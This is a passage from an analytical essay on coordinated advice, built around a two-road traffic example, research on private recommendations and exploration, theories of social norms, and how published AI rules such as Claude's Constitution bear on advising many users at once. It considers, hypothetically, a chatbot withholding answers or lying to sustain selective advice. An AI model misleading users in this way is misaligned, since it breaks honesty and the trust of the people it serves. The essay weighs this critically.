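| Nothing | 50.4 | 98.4 | 60 |
| The truth, in public | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A private recommendation | 50 | 60 | 52 |

A driver sent to the back road knows that it is clear and will take 40 minutes, so obeys. The others have to work out what the word "motorway" implies. Over 100 days, a driver hears it on 40 of the 80 clear days and on all 20 blocked days. The chance that the back road is clear, given this advice, is therefore

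(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 2/3.

A driver who disobeys takes 40 minutes if the road is clear and 100 if it isn't, so the expected time is 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 100 = 60 minutes. The motorway also takes 60 minutes, so drivers gain nothing by disobeying. The resulting average of 52 minutes is the lowest possible in this town, even if someone could assign every driver to a road.

No public announcement can do this. If an announcement leads everyone to put the chance of a blockage at q, they expect the back road to take 20 + 80q + 40x minutes. More people take it until the expected time reaches 60 minutes, or nobody does if it would exceed 60 even when empty. The average journey therefore takes 60 minutes whatever q is. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, note that public signals are generally inefficient in routing problems, so they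 study private ones. Bergemann and Morris give the broader rule that public messages suit an adviser who wants everyone to do the same thing, while private messages usually suit one who doesn't.

### Why uncertainty helps the adviser

Suppose an obstruction blocks the road on a share p of days and the app sends a share y of drivers there on clear days. A driver who ignores the advice to take the motorway saves 40(1 − y) minutes if the road is clear and loses 40 if it is blocked. Drivers obey if

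(1 − p)(1 − y) × 40(1 − y) ≤ 40p.

When blockages are rare, the app has to send more than half the drivers to the back road, because few would believe it might be blocked.

| Blocked days | Sent to the back road on clear days | Average trip (min) | Best possible average (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60 | 50 |
| 2% | 86% | 55.2 | 50.2 |
| 10% | 67% | 52 | 51 |
| 20% | 50% | 52 | 52 |
| 30% | 50% | 53 | 53 |

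With this adviser, trips are shorter in a town whose back road is blocked one day in ten than in a town whose back road never closes. In a related result for two roads, Cianfanelli and colleagues prove that private advice can more easily achieve the best average travel time when conditions vary more. A toll, by contrast, works even when drivers have no uncertainty about the roads.

Both papers assume that the adviser sticks to its announced rule, which Bergemann and Morris accept may be problematic in many settings. With blockages on 10% of days, the app could cut the average on a clear day from 51.1 minutes to 50 by breaking its rule and sending only half the drivers to the back road. But if drivers expected this, those sent to the motorway would stop following the advice. With blockages on 20% of days, breaking the rule would gain nothing, because the plan is already the best one for every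 day.

### Withholding an answer

The most obvious objection is that a driver who asks for the fastest road on a clear day may be sent to the slower one. The defence is that the rule is public and every driver averages 52 minutes under it, compared with 60 under full disclosure, so all drivers would have reason to accept it in advance. The obedience constraint also gives them some protection, because no driver can expect to do worse by following the advice than by ignoring it.

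This defence works better for a navigation app than for a chatbot. A driver who is told to take the motorway can ask a chatbot whether the back road is clear. If it truthfully says yes, the driver takes the back road, and once everyone learns to ask, the average returns to 60. If it refuses to answer only on days when the back road is clear, drivers can infer that from the refusal. To keep them from finding out, the chatbot would have to refuse every day or lie.

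A random draw also ignores people's reasons for travelling. Someone driving to a hospital may need the 20 minutes far more than the person who gets them. The app could ask about urgency, but drivers would soon learn which answer gets them the faster road.

### Equal treatment and repeated requests

In this example the app can't favour some users, for example by selling places on the back road. Suppose it sends the same people to the motorway every day. The advice then tells them nothing about the back road, so they still put the chance that it is clear at 80%. Taking it anyway would average 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 minutes, so they would stop following the app. Every driver needs at least a 50% chance of being sent to the back road on clear days to be willing to obey, and since only half of them can go, everyone must get exactly 50%. Unequal treatment becomes possible when drivers would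 obey with a smaller chance, as they would if the back road were blocked on 30% of days.

Drivers can also undo the plan by comparing messages. If the app sends one of two neighbours to the back road, both know it is clear. Asking the app twice has a similar effect if each request brings a new random draw. If everyone asked twice and took the back road whenever either answer sent them there, 75% would use it on clear days and the overall average would rise to 54 minutes. The app can prevent repeat draws by giving each person one answer a day, but neighbours could still compare theirs.

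### How many drivers need selective advice

*Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) allows for travellers who can't receive the adviser's signal or choose not to use it. Suppose that in the two-road town, too, only a share s of drivers use the app, which tells them the truth. The other drivers know how often the road is blocked and how the app's users behave, and choose the road that is better on average.

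| Share told the truth, s | App users (min) | Other drivers (min) | Everyone (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2 (the first to use it) | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50.4 | 60 | 55.2 |
| 0.75 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 56.8 | 60 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 60 | – | 60 |

In this example, the app can't do better than tell its users the truth until 75% of drivers use it, because the uninformed drivers already provide the variety that selective advice would create. Above that share, telling the truth helps the group less and less, while selective advice can keep lowering the average towards 52. The case for withholding anything therefore depends on the app's share of drivers on this particular road, and few apps are likely to have a share that large.

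A laboratory study, *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, partly supports this. Informing all users made things worse in the short run. But in the long run people adjusted their behaviour, and informing some or all of them gave better results than informing nobody. In the experiment with AI agents described earlier, warning roughly a quarter of them worked better than warning all or none.

### Users who leave for a rival

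Suppose everyone uses the coordinating app and a rival app starts up that only reports whether the back road is clear. The first driver to switch takes 40 minutes on clear days and 60 on blocked days, an average of 44, which is 8 minutes less than with the coordinating app. The other drivers have the same reason to switch. Once they all have, they are back at 60 minutes, and no driver can save time by returning to the first app alone. This is the same kind of prisoner's dilemma that the hockey players faced.

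Bergemann and Morris assume a single adviser in their theory. They also show that an adviser has less influence over people who have their own information, so traffic cameras and radio reports would reduce the app's influence, as a rival app would.

Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes from any two existing navigation services overlapped by 68 to 97%. A service that held some drivers back for the good of the rest would have to compete with several that didn't. A city could require every service to follow the same plan, but this would depend on the city's authority over the services, and drivers could still choose routes from their own knowledge.

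### Whether people obey

Most people follow a mediator's recommendations in laboratory experiments, according to Forges and Ray, though it is hard to tell why. But high obedience may not be enough. Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, compared private recommendations with a tax. Groups of five people chose repeatedly between a shared resource, which lost value as more people used it, and an alternative. In a good state, the alternative was better for everyone, and in a bad state, the group did best if exactly two people used the shared resource.

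Both measures helped in the good state, where the proportion using the shared resource fell from about 38% to 26%. In the bad state, the average number of users rose from 1.73 to 2.49 under the recommendations and fell from 2 to 1.38 under the tax. Overall, the tax raised welfare and the recommendations lowered it, even though participants followed 75% of them.

The recommendations revealed the bad state to some participants and left others unsure. About 27% of the unsure participants used the shared resource against advice, and Lu thinks some were gambling that the others would obey and leave it uncrowded. The tax also missed the best number of users in the bad state, by slightly more than the recommendations did. Lu judges the tax against a lower target of one user, which is best when people choose the same way in both states.

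A similar rate of disobedience would do less damage on the two roads. If a quarter of the drivers sent to the motorway took the back road instead, the average trip would take 55 minutes, still 5 minutes less than without advice. Nearly all the loss would come on blocked days, when the disobedient drivers would take 110 minutes.

The app can also give drivers more reason to follow its advice. If it sends 60% of drivers to the back road on clear days instead of 50%, the average trip lengthens by only about 20 seconds, to 52.3 minutes. But a driver who is told to take the motorway and ignores the advice now expects a trip of 65.5 minutes, so obeying saves 5.5 minutes instead of nothing.

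### The exploration problem

Selective advice can also help a group learn. Each person wants the option that looks best on present evidence, so one that looks slightly worse may never be tried. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) points out that this can last forever, even if there is little evidence against the option. The person who tries it bears the risk, while most of the benefit goes to those who come later, and this externality is behind the loss of shared evidence described in an earlier section. An adviser who collects everyone's results knows more than any one user and can use that knowledge to encourage people to try the option.

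*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows how to coordinate advice. Its example has two options, which we can think of as restaurants. The first restaurant's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and the second's anywhere from −5 to 5. Diners arrive one at a time, and each restaurant gives everyone the same experience. The first diner picks the first restaurant because its average value is 2 and the other's is 0.

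If the adviser publishes her score, the second diner tries the other restaurant only when it is below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise, every later diner goes to the first restaurant, and nobody finds out whether the other one is better.

Suppose the adviser keeps the score secret and recommends the second restaurant whenever the first scored below 1. If the second diner gets that recommendation, he infers that the first restaurant scored between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. He expects the same from the second restaurant, so he is just willing to go there. This policy doubles the chance that he tries the second restaurant, to one in three.

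The adviser may send the third diner to the second restaurant for either of two reasons. The second diner may have tried it and found it better, or the adviser may want the third diner to be the first to try it. The chance that it has already proved better makes her willing to follow the recommendation, even if the adviser also uses it for some trials when the first restaurant scored above 1. Later diners can accept a trial after still higher scores, because the adviser is increasingly likely to have tested both restaurants. As in the example of the two roads, people follow a recommendation that helps the group because it sometimes points them to the better option.

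Kremer and colleagues prove that only a limited number of diners ever have to take the chance, however many come later. The average loss, compared with what a planner who could give orders would achieve, therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of diners grows. If diners don't know their place in the queue, there is no loss, because each then wants whatever is best for the average diner, which is also what the adviser wants.

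The navigation service Waze has done something similar on real roads. Kremer and colleagues report that its president admitted Waze sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. The driver's trip then supplies the information for others. The researchers add that Waze must limit how often it "sacrifices" drivers this way, or it will lose them.

### Recommending to a random few

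*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) studies a service that can recommend a new product to some people and not others. Suppose each new film has a 40% chance of being good, and watching one is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 50%. Without recommendations, people would watch none. The service's own research confirms a quarter of the good films and never approves a bad one.

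Out of 100 films, 40 are good and the research confirms 10 of them. The service recommends those 10 to everyone. It also recommends each of the other 90, 30 of which are good, to a random third of viewers. A viewer therefore receives 10 + 30 = 40 recommendations, and exactly half of them, 10 + 10 = 20, are good, which is just enough to make viewers willing to watch. If the service recommended the unconfirmed films any more often, nobody would follow its advice.

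In this example, the chance that early viewing reveals a good film equals the share of people who watch it. The service therefore discovers another 10 good films, and later viewers have 20 instead of 10. But early viewers gain nothing overall from their 40 films, whereas an adviser that recommended only confirmed films would have given them 10 good ones. The group benefits if later viewers outnumber early ones.

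Che and Hörner find that such a service should at first recommend a new film to only a few people. Just after the film's release, the service has had little chance to learn about it, so viewers have reason to distrust a recommendation. The service can recommend the film to more people as its advice becomes more credible, and should stop if no good news arrives. Its recommendations are also more believable if it does more research of its own.

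*Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, presents this as a trade-off in which users as a group do better but some bear a heavier burden. A random draw gives everyone who arrives at the same time an equal chance of bearing it, but doesn't equalise the chances of early and late users, and people who like to try new films will always be early.

The designs so far require users to reason correctly about why they received a recommendation. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that relies less on this. It shows each user the actual choices and results of some earlier users, selected by a rule fixed in advance. The system splits early users into small groups that can't see each other's results. If one group has bad luck with the popular option, its members have a reason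 to try a different one, and later users see the results from many groups. This weakens the objection to withholding information, because users draw their own conclusions from real evidence, though they still don't see all of it.

Other researchers have worked on fairness to the options. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) mentions a method of exploring in which a worse option is never favored over a better one. This would protect a good restaurant from losing customers to a bad one, but it doesn't spread the burden of exploring among diners.

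### Routes and jobs in practice

Routing that takes account of other drivers' time has done well in simulations. Pappalardo and colleagues report a study in which socially optimal routing reduced the time lost to congestion by up to 30%, though whole trips would shorten by a smaller percentage. The simulations of self-driving cars in Ingolstadt and Provins, described earlier, also favoured this kind of routing. None of these results comes from real streets, and simulated cars follow every route they are given. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) is a theoretical study of private signals sent through drivers' own devices.

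Job sites face the same problem because a vacancy usually goes to one person. Suppose Ann is worth 90 in the first of two jobs and 80 in the second, while Bo is worth 80 in the first and 40 in the second. A recommender that considers them separately sends both to the first job. Ann gets it, and nobody applies for the second. If the recommender sends Ann to the second job and Bo to the first, both vacancies are filled, for a total of 160.

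*ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) describes a recommender that makes this kind of trade-off. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the best overall match between two sets, to spread vacancies more evenly over job seekers while still suggesting jobs that suit them. It performed well on both goals on two real job-market datasets. These tests can't show whether more people would find work, because nobody acted on the recommendations.

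*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) uses field experiments to design job recommendations but deliberately leaves out competition between job seekers. It ranks vacancies separately for each person and suggests that a later step could limit how often each vacancy appears. That step could matter because, in the Danish trial, the benefit of advice disappeared when adoption was high.

Job seekers may be less willing than drivers to follow coordinated advice. Ann does better in the first job, so if she finds the advertisement herself, she has good reason to apply even if the site recommends another. She might have a reason to follow the site's advice if it drew on information she lacked, such as how many strong applicants each vacancy already had.

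Sharing such information openly can help too. *Managing Congestion in a Matching Market via Demand Information Disclosure* describes a randomized field experiment in which a large dating app showed users how much demand there was for other users. Matching improved most when a message also explained what the demand implied about a person's capacity to respond. The effect came mainly from men and others who relied on sending the first message, the users who faced the most competition. People put off by a popular profile can spread out over thousands of others, unlike drivers with only two roads to choose from, who all end up on the second road if they are put off the first.

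### Coordinated advice to sellers

An adviser could use the same method to help competing sellers raise prices. If the adviser wants all of them to follow its advice knowingly, the obedience constraint gives buyers some protection. Forges and Ray cite a proof about a standard model of competing producers, in which the price falls linearly as total output rises and unit costs are constant. It shows that the only correlated equilibrium in this model is the ordinary competitive outcome.

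The three-firm experiment in the section on sellers used a market of this form. Joint profit is highest when each firm produces 16.5 units and earns about 817. But if a firm knew the other two were following advice to produce that amount, it could earn 1,089 by producing 33 units, so it would disobey the advice.

The participants in that experiment did cut output when they received biased advice, but they didn't know it was biased. The protection fails when sellers don't understand how the adviser makes its recommendations. It also weakens when the adviser has better information about demand than its clients do, or when the same sellers meet repeatedly and can punish each other for cutting prices.

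Coordinating drivers saves them time without making anyone else worse off, but sellers who coordinate profit at the expense of their customers, who are not the adviser's clients. Competition law already bans price-fixing agreements between rivals, and the case against RealPage rested partly on that ban. A general ban on coordinating advice across clients would also forbid the plan for the two roads, so a law would have to target only advice to competitors about what to charge or how much to sell.

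## Norms: advising each person as if advising everyone

When drivers know that the back road is clear, no recommendation gives them a selfish reason to take the motorway. A toll on the back road would, but an adviser can't charge one. A driver might still take the slower motorway because it is her turn, her neighbours take theirs, and they would think badly of her if she didn't.

The philosopher Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that such a rule exists only as long as people believe in it. In her theory, people follow a social norm on two conditions. They expect enough others to follow it, and they believe that others think they ought to follow it too. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, a review of one of her later books, describes this as a conditional preference. It is what separates a norm from other reasons for taking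 the motorway:

| Kind of rule | Why this driver takes the motorway | If other drivers stopped doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | She always has | She would carry on |
| Law | The police fine people who don't | She would still risk a fine |
| Private moral rule | She thinks it wrong to slow others down | She would carry on |
| Norm | Her neighbours take turns and expect her to | She would stop |

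Bicchieri notes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but no one accepts "the others did it too" as an excuse for murder. Like a norm, a convention such as how to greet strangers depends on what others do. But following a convention is in each person's interest, while someone who breaks a norm gains at other people's expense.

A norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria, one in which everyone follows the norm and one in which nobody does, as in Bicchieri's two-person example. Suppose the drivers in the two-road town agree to use the back road on alternate days. A driver who breaks the rule on a motorway day saves 20 minutes. If her neighbours' disapproval bothers her as much as a 25-minute delay would, she keeps to the rule. But if hardly anyone keeps to it, nobody disapproves, and she has no reason to keep to it.

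Bicchieri also reports that people's own beliefs about what is right often don't predict what they do. Their beliefs about what their group believes predict it better. A chatbot that privately persuades one driver that taking turns is fair may therefore change very little, because the driver also needs to know that others are taking turns, and a private conversation doesn't show her that.

### Shared resources without an authority

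The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals for themselves, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes how fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, shared out fishing sites of very unequal quality. Every September they drew lots for the sites. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, and one site west after that, so everyone had a turn at the best places. A fisherman who had waited for a good site would notice an intruder and object, so the rule took almost no effort to enforce.

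In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements for sharing a resource, it was clear who had the right to use it, and the users could change the rules. The users, or people answerable to them, watched for violations, and the penalty for a first offence was usually small.

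Ostrom's cases also include failures. In Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, on Turkey's west coast, fishermen failed to limit their numbers or agree on rules. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues checked her list of features shared by successful communities against 91 later studies and found it well supported, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

Alternating days on the back road is a version of the Alanya rotation. It would be easiest to enforce if each driver's days depended on something visible, such as whether their number plate is odd or even. It would also need a boundary. If commuters from the next town filled every space the residents left, the residents would give up the road for no benefit.

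Users of a chatbot have almost none of these advantages. They don't know who the other users are or whether those users followed the advice. But the developer can see how many people asked the same question, and a navigation company can also see which road they took. Such a company could tell a driver that 80% of users had taken their turn that week, which would give the driver the first of Bicchieri's two expectations. Publishing a low figure would weaken the norm.

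### Doing the best for each and doing worse for all

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit collected everyday cases with the same structure as the hockey league. Each commuter gets to work faster by car, but if all drive, they are all slower than if they had taken the bus. Each soldier is safer if he runs away, but if all run, more die. When the sea is overfished, each fisherman does better by trying to catch more, but if all do, they catch less in total.

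Parfit did not think such cases refute self-interest as a theory of what is rational for one person, since it was never meant as advice to a group. He thought they were a bigger problem for ordinary morality, which is supposed to work when everybody follows it. Suppose two parents can each protect either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a greater one. Under ordinary morality, parents should put their own children first, but if both do, both children suffer the greater harm.

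An adviser loyal to each client is in a similar position. A navigation service that gives every driver the quickest road does its duty to each of them, but they all end up with a 60-minute trip. Because the service advises all the drivers, though, it is more like one parent responsible for both children, who could choose easily. It goes wrong only if it treats each request as though it had no other clients.

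Parfit also explained why this mistake is easy to miss. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that makes a thousand victims' pain very slightly worse. No victim notices the effect of any one button, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody noticeably can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. In a town of 1,000 drivers, one more car on the back road delays each driver already there by only about two seconds, so a developer who reviewed the app's answers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

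Making an adviser care about everyone isn't always enough to get the best result. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan described two people who can each press a button. If both press, the world gains 10 units of value. If neither presses, it gains 6, and if only one does, it gains nothing. Suppose neither presses. They miss the best result even though each has done the best they could for the world, given what the other did, because pressing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0.

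Regan proved that no moral theory can guarantee the best joint result if it only specifies which act each person should perform. People also have to find out who else is willing to co-operate. In his theory, they should identify those people first and then do their part in the best plan available to that group, given what people outside it will do.

The same numbers could describe two friends who use a mediocre messaging service. They would be better off if both switched to another one, but worse off if only one did. Each asks a chatbot whether to switch. If it assumes the other friend will stay, it advises both to stay, and its assumption turns out to be true. It would make this mistake even if it cared equally about both friends. But if it knew it was advising both, it could tell them to switch together. Parfit's cases show the risk for an adviser that puts each user first, and Regan's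 show the risk for one that wants the best for everyone but takes other people's behaviour as fixed.

### "What if everyone did that?"

People already have a way to avoid both mistakes. They can ask what would happen if everyone did the same. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues tested how far this question guides moral judgement. In one story, people on holiday fish in a lake, and one man wants to use a new hook that catches far more fish. The lake can sustain a few such hooks but not many. Participants judged him more harshly when many others also wanted to use the hook than when few did, though his own fishing did the same harm either way. Children showed a similar pattern.

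The participants were asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook did so. Asking what would happen if everyone did something, whether or not they wanted to, faces a familiar objection that it would rule out becoming a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. The participants' version avoids this objection because few people want to be dentists. Likewise, the relevant group for an adviser is everyone who would ask the same question and follow the answer.

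The economist John Roemer turned the idea into a theory of equilibrium, set out at length in *How We Cooperate* (2019). In an ordinary equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In the simplest form of what Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, nobody would prefer everyone to switch to the same alternative.

Suppose a driver takes the back road with probability p, while a share x of the town's drivers are on it. Her average trip in minutes is

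T(p, x) = p(20 + 40x) + 60(1 − p).

If she treats x as fixed, the trip gets shorter as p rises, as long as x is below 1. Everyone therefore moves to p = 1, and the trip takes 60 minutes. If she instead asks which p she would like everyone to use, x equals p, and the trip takes

T(p, p) = 60 − 40p(1 − p).

The average trip time is lowest at p = 1/2, at 50 minutes. If each driver tosses a coin every morning, the town reaches the social optimum without charging a toll or hiding the state of the road. The drivers don't have to be unselfish, since each chooses the rule that gives her the shortest trip if everyone uses it.

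The coin splits drivers without regard to how much they need the time. When half the drivers valued an hour at £18 and half at £6, those in a hurry took the back road under the £4 toll. The coin saves every driver 10 minutes on average, which is worth £3 to those in a hurry and £1 to the rest. With the toll and an equal refund, those in a hurry gain £4 and the rest gain £2. A norm could achieve the same split by reserving the back road for people in a hurry, but it would depend on drivers being honest about whether they were.

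The question also has an answer when nothing is scarce. In the inflation example, the group's average is most accurate when hardly any of the 1,000 people ask the chatbot before sending in an estimate. Everyone would therefore choose a rule of estimating first and asking afterwards. People lose almost nothing by following it, since they can still use the chatbot's figure for their household budgets. Likewise, a programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot's help could spend five minutes posting the solution in public. A chatbot could suggest both practices, though nobody could easily check who had followed them.

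### When only some people follow the rule

Drivers who toss the coin can't make the others do so. Suppose a share c of drivers toss the coin and the rest always take the back road. The back road then takes 60 − 20c minutes.

| Share who follow the rule, c | Followers (min) | Others (min) | Everyone (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (the first to follow) | 60 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 57.5 | 55 | 55.6 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 50 | 52.5 |
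| 0.75 | 52.5 | 45 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 (the first to stop) | 50 |

If only half the drivers follow the rule, it still brings three-quarters of the possible gain, and the followers are better off than if nobody had followed it. The first person to follow it loses nothing, because both roads then take 60 minutes. But drivers who ignore the rule always gain twice as much as those who follow it, and the gap widens as more drivers follow it. Such a norm may be easier to start than to maintain. Bicchieri describes a similar problem in experiments where people face the same dilemma repeatedly. Participants begin by co-operating, then stop when they find that it now puts them at a disadvantage.

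If half the drivers won't follow the rule and always take the back road, tossing a coin is also no longer the best plan for the town. The average trip falls to 50 minutes if all the followers take the motorway every day. Regan's theory recommends this, provided the followers know what the others are doing. The followers would then spend 60 minutes on every trip and gain nothing, while those who refused to co-operate spent 40. The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that people need not do more than their share would be if everyone did their part. On that view, the followers can go on tossing the coin.

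In other situations, a rule that would be best if everyone followed it does harm when only some people do. If only one of the two friends switches messaging services, they can no longer reach each other. An adviser therefore has to estimate how many people will follow its advice before recommending such a rule.

### What developers' published rules say

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. It comes close to the universalizing question when it says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them.

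Their examples, however, concern misuse. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can answer. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one person in a million would misuse the answer. In the case of the two roads, nobody who asks means any harm, and the harm comes from many people using a correct answer as intended. The same exercise could reveal this kind of harm, but Askell and colleagues don't say what Claude should do about it.

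They discuss scale more directly when they turn to opinion, warning that if Claude nudged many people towards its own views, it could have an "outsized effect on society". They want it to avoid "a homogenization of views". By default, it should offer balanced information on political questions and keep its opinions on the most divisive ones to itself. They also say Claude should be cautious about acting on its own judgement, partly because its mistakes can repeat across many conversations. The same concern applies to universalized advice, because if the rule is mistaken, everyone who asks receives it.

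Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side when it negotiates for someone, without representing that side's interests. Both examples assume that someone else protects the people affected, by writing safety codes or by negotiating for them. The drivers whom one more car delays on the back road have neither protection.

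The rules on honesty are stricter. Claude should basically never lie, and it should not mislead people through selective emphasis. These rules are hard to reconcile with a scheme that works only if drivers don't know whether the back road is clear, but they are compatible with a norm, because people can follow a norm while knowing all the facts. Claude could tell a driver that the back road would save her 20 minutes, that residents take turns on it, and that today isn't her turn.

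If a city offered the service, it could also instruct Claude to send a driver to the slower road. Askell and colleagues let the organisations that build on Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. They don't settle whether this instruction would only restrict Claude's help or would turn Claude against the driver's basic interests.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version, from May 2024, told models not to try to change anyone's mind and asked them to consider benefits and harms to a broad range of people, including the general public. A 2025 version says the assistant should not steer users to pursue its own agenda. These rules address one-sided influence, but they are less helpful where no answer is neutral, as in the two-road example, where telling every driver the truth leads to the worst equilibrium.

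### Experiments on AI advice and co-operation

Universalized advice can work only if people will give something up when advised to. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib and colleagues tested whether AI advice affects honesty. Their 1,572 participants rolled a die in private and earned more if they reported a higher number. Those who first read advice that encouraged lying reported higher numbers than those who read no advice. Advice that encouraged honesty made no clear difference. The results were much the same whether a person or an AI had written the advice, and whether or not participants knew which.

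This is a bad sign for advising drivers to take the motorway, because people followed advice that earned them money and ignored advice that cost them money. But false reports harmed only the experimenters, and the advice did not establish that other participants were being honest, so it did not create a norm by Bicchieri's definition.

Moral judgements seem easier to shift than behaviour. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023), reports an experiment in which 767 Americans read advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides at different times, and participants tended to agree with whichever answer they read. Most said they would have reached the same judgement without it. AI can also prompt generosity, as in the charity test described earlier, though that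 effect did not seem to last.

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (Kevin McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging result. Groups of people played a game in which co-operating cost a player money and benefited that player's neighbours in a network. An AI that could see the whole network recommended which connections players should make or break, without asking them to co-operate. By the end of the game, 77.7% of choices in these groups were co-operative, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections never changed.

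The AI tended to move players who refused to co-operate into small groups of co-operative people rather than isolate them, and these players often began to co-operate too. This fits the idea that people follow a norm when they see others following it. The approach required an adviser that could see the whole group and partly control who met whom, and a chatbot that answers one person at a time can do neither.

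An AI that acts for people may weaken norms. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that about 95% of people reported die rolls honestly when they did it themselves. When they could give the task to an AI by setting a general goal, such as more profit or more accuracy, fewer than a fifth were honest. Perhaps they felt less responsible for a lie they had not told themselves. None of these experiments tested advice to take turns, or to do whatever would be best if everybody did it.

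### Who counts as everyone

The answer to the universalizing question depends on whom it includes. If each of the two landlords in the section on sellers asks which rent he would like both to charge, the answer is $900, which maximises their joint profit. By Roemer's definition, that is a Kantian equilibrium between landlords, but it leaves out the renters, who would pay $100 more than under competition. An adviser that applied the question only to its clients could become the centre of a cartel while following an apparently moral rule.

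Existing norms are not a safe guide either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that many norms are inefficient and widely unpopular. Bicchieri's most extreme example is honour killing, in which families murder women they accuse of shaming them. She suggests that everyone might be better off without the norm, but a family that abandons it alone faces ridicule and loses its standing. A chatbot that advised each family to do what its neighbours expected would help sustain the norm.

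If developers write new norms instead, a few companies decide how millions of people should behave. Developers could ask the public, as Anthropic (2023) did for an earlier set of principles. It reports high consensus on most statements, though the participants formed two opinion groups. A popular principle can still give poor results. The blogger Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, objects that both professional ethicists and ordinary intuition go badly wrong where scale or long-term equilibria matter. The participants in the fishing study did well with a simple threshold, but few people would guess that the best rule for the two roads is to toss a coin.

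This objection is weak for route advice, because everyone wants a shorter trip and anyone can check the arithmetic. It is much stronger in politics. People who disagree about a tax also disagree about which view of it would be best for everyone to hold, so a chatbot can't find a neutral answer by asking that question. It can still ask which ways of forming a view would be best for everyone to use, and encourage people, for example, to read the case against their own view.

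### Loyalty to one user or to all of them

A user who asks for the quickest road expects to get it, and an adviser that recommends a slower one seems to betray her. Professionals sometimes limit what they do for a client for the sake of others. For example, a doctor may refuse to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold, partly because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. But the antibiotic would not have cured the cold anyway, while a driver steered away from a faster back road loses time.

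The conflict is smaller for an adviser with many clients. Suppose half the drivers in the two-road town follow one app's recommendations, while the rest always take the back road. The result depends on whom the app's designers want to serve.

| Aim of the app | Its advice | Its users (min) | Others (min) | Everyone (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each user, taking everyone else as fixed | Back road every day | 60 | 60 | 60 |
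| Best for its users together | Back road half the time | 55 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Best for the whole town | Motorway every day | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The app that tries hardest to serve each user does no better for its users than one that sacrifices them all to the rest of the town. Users do best when the app flips a coin to choose each one's road. If the app serves a share s of drivers and sends each of them to the back road with probability q, their average trip takes 60 − 40sq(1 − q) minutes, which is lowest at q = 1/2 whatever the share. So an adviser that cares only about its own clients, but considers them together, has reason to give the advice they would choose for everyone.

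The benefit depends on s. If half the drivers use the app, the rule saves each user 5 minutes, but if only 1% do, it saves 6 seconds, which may not be worth explaining. Loyalty to the clients as a group gives the adviser a reason to recommend the rule, but a user whose coin sends her to the motorway has a selfish reason to ignore it, because she can save time by doing so, 10 minutes if half the drivers use the app.

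The users also have to agree that the adviser serves them together. They would probably accept this more readily if they knew the rule before they signed up, as members of a club know that they will have to share the tennis court. It would be harder to accept if they were competing for something only one of them could have, such as a job. Choosing between two applicants by coin toss still leaves one without the job, and an applicant told it is someone else's turn may reasonably look for another adviser.

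### Advisers that ignore the rule

A rival app that always recommends the faster road would offer drivers a 50-minute trip instead of 55. Users would gradually switch to it, and the rule would then benefit everyone less. Selective advice has the same weakness, but a norm may give people a reason to stay, because they may not want to be known as queue-jumpers. That pressure is weak when the app is on a private phone.

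Developers are better placed than their users to keep a norm. There are only a few large ones, they expect to deal with each other for years, and each can find out what the others recommend by asking their chatbots. Their situation is much closer to that of the Alanya fishermen than to that of a thousand strangers on a road. Published rules also help, because others can check whether a company's model follows them. Competition law would limit such a norm, because companies that agree on what to tell their customers about prices may be running a cartel.

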